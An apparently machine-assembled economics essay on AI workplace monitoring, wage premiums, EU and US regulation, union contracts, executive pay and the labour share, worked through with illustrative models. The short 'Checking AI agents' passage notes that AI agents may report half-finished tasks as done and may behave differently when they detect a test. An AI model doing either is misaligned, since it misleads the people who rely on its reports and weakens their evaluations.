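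Monitoring records could also help good workers get better offers elsewhere. Suppose an agent is worth $26 an hour to any call centre but earns $20. Other employers can't tell good agents from average ones, so they offer $19, which is what the average applicant is worth. If the agent could show verified scores, another call centre could offer up to $26, and the present employer would have to come close to matching it. Weak agents would lose, because an employer who saw their scores would offer less than $19. Withholding their scores wouldn't help them for long, because once most good agents show theirs, employers will assume that applicants who don't are hiding bad ones.

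Employers now usually keep the records when a worker leaves. Ekelhart and colleagues argue that systems could separate what a worker might fairly take to a new job, such as prompts and general lessons, from client details and company procedures. The system would have to tag each item with its author, source and confidentiality when the worker creates it, because sorting the items later is often impossible. Employers have little reason to pay for such a system, since it would make their best workers easier to poach.

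### What the European rules change

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. If a platform controls how they work, the law presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are usually entitled to a minimum wage, which limits individualised pay. In the delivery example, a floor of $15 would raise the first two drivers' pay from $10 and $12 to $15. All three would still be worth hiring, and the company's profit would fall from $20 to $12. If the floor were above $20, the company would hire none of them.

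The directive also bars platforms from processing data to predict whether people will organise, and from processing data about their emotional state. According to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*, humans must take or review decisions with major consequences for workers, and platforms must be open about how their algorithms manage people. Human review makes each sanction more expensive, so platforms have less reason to impose many small ones on weak evidence.

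Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law, and several were late. Szabová wrote in August that progress across the EU had been slow and that key Czech provisions should take effect on January 1, 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026). The directive lets each country decide what counts as control, so the presumption could be strong in one country and nearly useless in another. It is too early to have evidence on how the directive affects pay.

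For most employees, who don't work through platforms, the main EU limits come from the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban removes one way for employers to tell which workers are unhappy enough to leave or anxious enough to accept less. It doesn't cover software that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages, because text isn't biometric data.

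The act also treats AI that evaluates workers or decides on their promotion or dismissal as high-risk. Employers will have to tell staff about it, assign someone competent to oversee it and keep its logs. These duties raise the cost of using the software and create records that workers could use in a dispute. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, European employees depend mostly on data protection law. Dubal and Negrón found that European app workers who used that law to get explanations of their pay gained little, because the systems changed too often for the explanations to help them predict their income.

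### What the American rules change

California has gone furthest among American states. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in 2025. Employers may no longer fire or discipline someone based on AI alone. If they rely mainly on AI, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or a personnel file, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must give the worker a written notice that describes the data and names someone who can explain the decision.

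Some employers may also gain from corroboration, because false accusations raise the wage needed to prevent shirking. A review that takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour adds $100 to the cost of a dismissal, which is small compared with the cost of recruiting a replacement. The added cost matters more when warnings are frequent. But a manager who bases evaluations on the software's scores will repeat its mistakes. The act also covers only discipline and dismissal, so employers can still use AI scores to set raises and bonuses.

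Other new California laws bar employers from using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states and from using AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) in May, but the governor vetoed it on June 2. The bill would have stopped employers from using surveillance data as a substantial factor in setting an individual's wage. Employers could still have varied pay with seniority or with the tasks the worker had to perform, if they disclosed how. In the delivery example, the bill would have restored the single rate of $12 and the first driver's $2 rent, but the third driver would have lost the work.

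Elsewhere, states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. From January 2027, Colorado employers must tell applicants and staff when software materially influences important decisions about them, and explain any adverse outcome, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). Connecticut has passed a similar law on hiring, which applies to tools used after October 1, 2027. Neither state requires employers to check their software for bias. As with warehouse quotas, knowing about the software gives workers more bargaining power mainly if they can go elsewhere. MultiState also reports that few employers comply with New York City's law, the first to regulate AI in private employers' hiring.

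### What unions have negotiated

None of these laws gives American workers a share in AI trained on their work. Under American copyright law, what employees produce on the job generally belongs to the employer, and state privacy laws often exclude employment data. Cullen and colleagues point to one union contract that goes further. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won terms that bar studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. As with collective ownership, a studio can't get around the contract by finding an actor willing to sign away the protection for less. But each actor still decides whether to consent, so the union doesn't bargain over the price of everyone's recordings at once.

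Contracts can also limit how employers use monitoring data. The Teamsters' agreement with UPS lets the company track its trucks but has long barred it from firing drivers solely on the basis of GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. California law now requires something close to this for AI. I know of no study that compares pay or dismissals at employers with such clauses to those at similar employers without them.

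Contractors would find it harder to copy these deals, because competition law treats them as separate businesses, which can break the law by agreeing on prices. Some economists and lawyers want to extend employees' exemption to them. Truth on the Market's *Cartels With Benefits* (2026) objects that courts would then have to decide how dependent a contractor must be to qualify, for a group that ranges from truckers to estate agents. The group also includes people who earn a living producing training data for AI. In a survey by CWA, an American communications union, 52 percent of data workers thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought it would replace their own.

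## Who would gain if advanced AI made monitoring nearly free?

Better monitoring can remove the wage premium that some workers earn because their work is hard to check. A warehouse picker whose scanner already logs every gap between items has almost no premium left to lose, but a lawyer whose work nobody has time to check may have a large one. Owners, customers and AI suppliers could all gain, and how much each gains depends on which of them face competition.

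| Group | What is at stake | Likely direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely tracked low-wage workers | A tiny premium and some control over their pace | Small further loss, or a gain if the software makes fewer mistakes | Models |
| Professionals whose work is hard to check | A larger premium | Premium falls, but strong performers may earn more | Models and indirect evidence |
| Supervisors | The job itself | Fewer posts | Arithmetic and weak evidence on layers |
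| Top managers | Pay that boards offer because luck hides bad decisions | Down only if boards monitor them | One model |
| Owners | Savings on wages and supervisors | Up, until competition passes the savings on | Models, and studies of restaurants and minibuses |
| Customers | Lower prices and better service | Up where sellers compete | Measured for grocery scanners, not for AI |
| AI suppliers | Fees for the software | Small with many rivals, large with few | Models and current prices |

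### Pickers and professionals

When one employer improves its monitoring and the others don't, the premium it must pay to deter shirking is (b + r)e/q, where b is the rate at which workers leave, r is the discount rate, e is the cost of effort and q is the rate at which shirkers are caught. Suppose a picker's effort costs $3 an hour, half of the staff leave each year and the discount rate is 5%. An employer whose supervisor catches a slacking picker three times a year has to pay a premium of 55 cents an hour. With a scanner that catches one every working day, the premium is less than a cent. If better monitoring cut pickers' pay this way, nearly all of the loss came when the scanners arrived.

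Suppose an engineer or in-house lawyer's effort costs $10 an hour, they have a one in ten chance of leaving each year, and their employer would take two years on average to notice careless work. The premium is $3 an hour. If AI cut the delay to a month, it would fall to about 13 cents. These figures are invented, but professionals would have more to lose than pickers under almost any others, because their careless work takes so much longer to detect. The $3 may be too high, because the risk of being fired and losing their reputation also discourages lawyers from careless work.

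Low-wage workers once had other sources of power too. In 1937, General Motors workers shut down much of the company with sit-down strikes in a few factories, because parts could take only one route through the plants. *Power, luck and ideology in a model of executive pay* (Skott and Guy, 2013) attributes this rigidity to the limited information systems of the time. According to *Power Biased Technical Change*, better coordination and control from the 1970s onwards reduced the rents of people lower in corporate hierarchies.

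Warehouse pickers still have some control over their pace, and employers still have to guess the lowest pay each picker would accept. AI could reduce that control and make the guess more accurate. It could also help pickers, since a camera that can distinguish a picker delayed by a blocked aisle from an idle one would remove some of the false idle time that scanners record.

Hubbard's trucking research suggests that professionals might gain, because better measurement should raise the productivity and pay of workers whose performance is hard to judge. They can gain even if the premium disappears. Suppose closer checking leads the engineer to produce $6 more an hour at an extra effort cost of $2, creating $4 of new surplus, while the premium falls by nearly $3. The engineer gains only by getting more than about 70 percent of the new surplus, which is plausible where many firms want engineers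 and unlikely where one firm dominates.

Some professionals would gain much more than others. *(Over-)Measuring the Working Man*, by HughPickens.com, summarises the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that pay gaps grow as employers get better at measuring what each worker produces. If one engineer produces $60 of output an hour and another $100, an employer that can't tell them apart might pay both $80. Once the employer can measure the difference, competition would move their pay towards $60 and $100, with no change in the total.

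Hubbard's prediction also depends on whether the measure suits the work. Blumberg (2020) describes Aruna Ranganathan's study of a garment factory in Bangalore where some work stations had radio tags that counted output. Counting raised productivity on simple tasks and lowered it on complex ones. Software that judges quality might avoid this problem, but nobody has shown that it does.

Pay could also shift between low-skill and professional workers. In Skott and Guy's 2007 model, the workers whom employers learn to monitor fall behind the others in pay, and those were low-skill workers. If AI makes professional work as easy to monitor as scanners made warehouse work, the same mechanism would narrow the pay gap. Warehouse pickers' pay could then rise relative to engineers' even if employers monitored pickers as closely as before.

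### Supervisors

Supervisors would lose mainly through job cuts rather than pay cuts of a few cents an hour. In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 front-line workers, raising the number of workers per supervisor from 8 to 40 would cut supervisors from 1,250 to 250. A supervisor earning $35 an hour who had to return to front-line work at $25 would lose $10 an hour, more than three times the engineer's premium.

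Supervisors who keep their jobs might gain. They would settle disputes over the software's scores, coach workers and handle cases the software gets wrong, and few others in the firm could replace them. In Western Europe the pay gap between supervisors and their staff has grown, especially where firms used more digital monitoring tools. But those tools mostly gave supervisors more information. Software that also evaluates the information and drafts the coaching notes takes over part of the supervisor's job, so the pay gap may not keep growing.

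### Can boards monitor executives?

A company's board hires and pays the chief executive on behalf of shareholders. The board can see profits, but not how carefully the chief executive made each decision, and a bad year may be nobody's fault. Skott and Guy adapt the Shapiro–Stiglitz model to this problem.

In their model, a diligent chief executive adds *D* to profits, and a careless or self-serving one subtracts *D*. Luck then moves profits up or down by anything up to *L*. The board's best policy is to fire the chief executive only when profits fall below the worst result that a diligent one could have had. If *L* is larger than *D*, a self-serving chief executive falls below that line with probability *D/L* in any year. Pay then has to be at least

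w = h + e + k·e·L/D,

where *h* is the chief executive's outside option, *e* is the cost of diligence, and *k* combines the discount rate, turnover and a fired chief executive's chance of getting another such post. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a 10 percent yearly chance of leaving for other reasons, and ten candidates for every post, *k* is 0.18.

The table assumes that *D* is $10 million and that *h* and *e* are $1 million a year each.

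| Most that luck can add or subtract | Chance that a year's profits expose a self-serving chief executive | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5% | $5.64 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $3.82 million |
| $50 million | 20% | $2.91 million |
| $20 million | 50% | $2.36 million |

Skott and Guy think that information technology moved companies up this table. It helped create winner-take-all markets and shorten product lives, which made individual firms' fortunes more volatile. In *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch*, Skott (2023) argues that new technology let firms watch many low-paid workers more closely while making it harder for owners to judge top managers.

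AI could move companies back down. A board could use it to estimate what profits should have been, given prices, demand and rivals' results, so less of the result would look like luck. It could also use software to read the contracts and internal reports that directors have no time for. If this halved *L* from $100 million to $50 million, pay in the example would fall by $0.9 million.

This is an inference from the model, and no study appears to have tested it. Executives, unlike pickers, usually choose the company's software and decide what the board sees. Many executive decisions take years to prove right or wrong. AI may also make markets more volatile, which would raise *L* again. If the stakes of good decisions grew in the same proportion, pay would not change, because it depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*.

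Monitoring would also not remove other causes of high executive pay. Skott and Guy add fairness to their model by assuming that executives work less diligently when they feel underpaid compared with executives elsewhere. Under that assumption, even a board that could see everything would have to pay the going rate. Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout attribute half of the increase in average manager pay to firms' growing market power, which has little to do with what boards can observe. Top managers could therefore keep most of their pay even if boards monitored them well.

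### How competition divides the savings

Owners collect the savings from cheaper monitoring first. In the 10,000-worker firm, having each manager supervise more workers saved up to $5.90 per front-line worker hour. A call-centre agent who takes 10,700 calls in a 2,000-hour year handles 5.35 calls an hour, so the same saving would be up to about $1.10 a call.

If several call centres compete for the same clients, they will cut their prices by up to $1.10 a call. If they compete for scarce agents, they will instead raise pay by up to $5.90 an hour. Where plenty of people would take the job at its current pay, call centres have no reason to raise it, and the clients get the savings. A call centre that is the only large employer in town and has no rival for its clients can keep all the savings.

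Workers usually seem to get some share of their firm's success. Wallskog, Bloom and colleagues (2024) found in *Within-Firm Pay Inequality and Productivity* that people at more productive American firms earn more at every pay level. Productive firms may also hire better people, so sharing in the firm's success may not explain the whole difference.

Consumers gain if the client passes the lower cost on. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* illustrates this with computers, which do an enormous amount of work but account for little household spending because computation costs almost nothing. Grocery prices fell after shops installed scanners, which fits this pattern. Service may not improve, though. Trackers on Nairobi's minibuses didn't make rides safer for passengers, because speeding cost the owners little.

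AI suppliers could take most of the savings. Scoring an agent's calls with AI costs about $300 to $770 a year and saves about $11,800 on managers, so a supplier without rivals could charge close to $11,800. Suppliers can't do this now because buyers have many models to choose from. Laskar and colleagues tested 22 for this one job.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a dominant supplier that charges one fee for each use and another for access. Usage fees raise the costs of the firms that buy AI, and access fees keep new firms out of the market. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. The wages displaced workers could earn elsewhere limit both fees, because firms would go back to hiring people if AI cost too much. Athey and Scott Morton assume that the supplier is foreign, so the fees also leave the country.

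Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point about AI as a whole. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said that competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", while concentration would send the gains to the owners of a few companies. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he also said workers' bargaining power will help determine how widely people share the benefits.

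### When AI can do the job itself

Monitoring affects wages only while people hold the jobs. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers into three groups. AI can replace workers in the first group, such as customer service staff, routine coders and legal clerks. Workers in the second group, such as machine learning engineers, help build AI. Workers in the third group, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor can be replaced by it, but they can use it at work.

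Because AI does the same work as the first group, no firm will pay them more than the AI would cost. As AI improves, its price falls and so do their wages, even though the economy is growing. The third group's pay grows in line with total output, and the AI builders' pay grows faster. Among professionals, a legal clerk may therefore lose a monitoring premium and then the job, while a doctor may lose only the premium.

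Cheap monitoring could delay the replacement of some workers. In the call-centre example, an agent has to earn about $19.17 an hour under a human reviewer, and managers who each supervise eight agents add about $7.20, bringing the total to roughly $26. If software scores every call and each manager supervises 40 agents, the total is about $20.50. If an AI that handled the calls itself cost $23 an hour, the firm would replace agents monitored by human reviewers but keep those monitored by software. Once the AI cost less than $19, no amount of monitoring would save the job, because the firm would have to pay the agent less than they could earn elsewhere to match it.

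Automation can also reduce the wage premium without any change in monitoring. In the first Shapiro–Stiglitz example, where shirkers were caught once a year, the premium was $20.25 an hour because fired workers found new jobs in a little over three months. If AI eliminated enough jobs to double that search time, a premium of $10.75 an hour would be enough to deter shirking. An economist who saw pay fall after an employer introduced AI could easily attribute the drop to monitoring when automation had caused it.

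Workers may feel threatened by closer monitoring and by replacement at the same time. In *RoboTruckers*, a draft chapter on trucking, Karen Levy (2021) calls this a "double threat". Truckers had spent about 15 years under increasingly close surveillance, and now they also heard that AI might take their jobs.

Economists disagree about whether expensive AI would protect the workers it can replace. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI, so firms adopt it more slowly and these workers' wages fall less, but total surplus is also smaller. Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" in which cheap AI lowers displaced workers' wages, and a later price rise lowers them again because the industries that use AI shrink and need fewer of these workers. This happens only if AI is cheap enough to have replaced much of the skilled labour in those industries too. Both papers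 are about AI that does workers' jobs, so neither shows what would happen if a monopolist sold AI only for monitoring.

### Checking AI agents

A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents still has to check their work, because an agent can confidently give a customer a wrong answer or report a half-finished task as done. Software can score an agent's calls for the same few cents as a person's. But the threat of dismissal doesn't motivate an agent, so the firm doesn't need to pay a wage premium and couldn't use one to get better work.

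AI agents can be much cheaper to audit than people. Because people behave differently, each worker needs a separate sample, and the earlier figure of 200 human reviews per worker would cost $200,000 to $400,000 for a team of 100. If the same AI model did all 100 jobs, 200 reviews could be enough in total. The firm would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model or the type of calls changed.

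The same uniformity lets a single mistake do more damage. One careless human agent in a team of 100 spoils about 1 percent of the calls, whereas a flaw in a shared model can spoil every call of a certain type. Automated checking may not catch the flaw, because a scoring model with similar training may miss the same errors. Scores are also weak evidence if the AI agent behaves differently when it detects a test.

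People will therefore still have to check some of the work, and their effort is hard to see. In the earlier example of a worker who could submit an AI's answer unread, checking cost $1 and the employer had to pay a $50 bonus when the AI was wrong 2 percent of the time. By planting a known error in every fifth answer, the employer could lower the bonus to less than $5. People who check AI may earn the premium for hard-to-monitor work until employers learn to monitor them too.

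### What the labour share can and can't show

The gains could show up in labour's share of income. US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That year may be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

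A different official measure, the share of output paid to workers as compensation, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026). The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000.

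No study shows how much of this fall, if any, came from monitoring. Language models can't be the main cause, because most of the fall happened before employers could use them to judge work. GDN Online lists older forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent gap between pay and profits also largely predate the AI boom. Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far.

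As a rough calculation, suppose 5 percent of all pay were a premium for unseen effort, and AI removed all of it without changing employment or output. The 49.6 percent share would fall by about 2.5 percentage points. That would be a large transfer, but less than a quarter of the 11-point fall in the other measure since 2000.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If a worker who earns $20 an hour and produces $40 starts to produce $44 and gets a $1 raise, labour's share drops from 50 to 48 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced workers' share. But monitoring that only removes a wage premium adds no output, so the same fall in labour's share would leave workers worse off.
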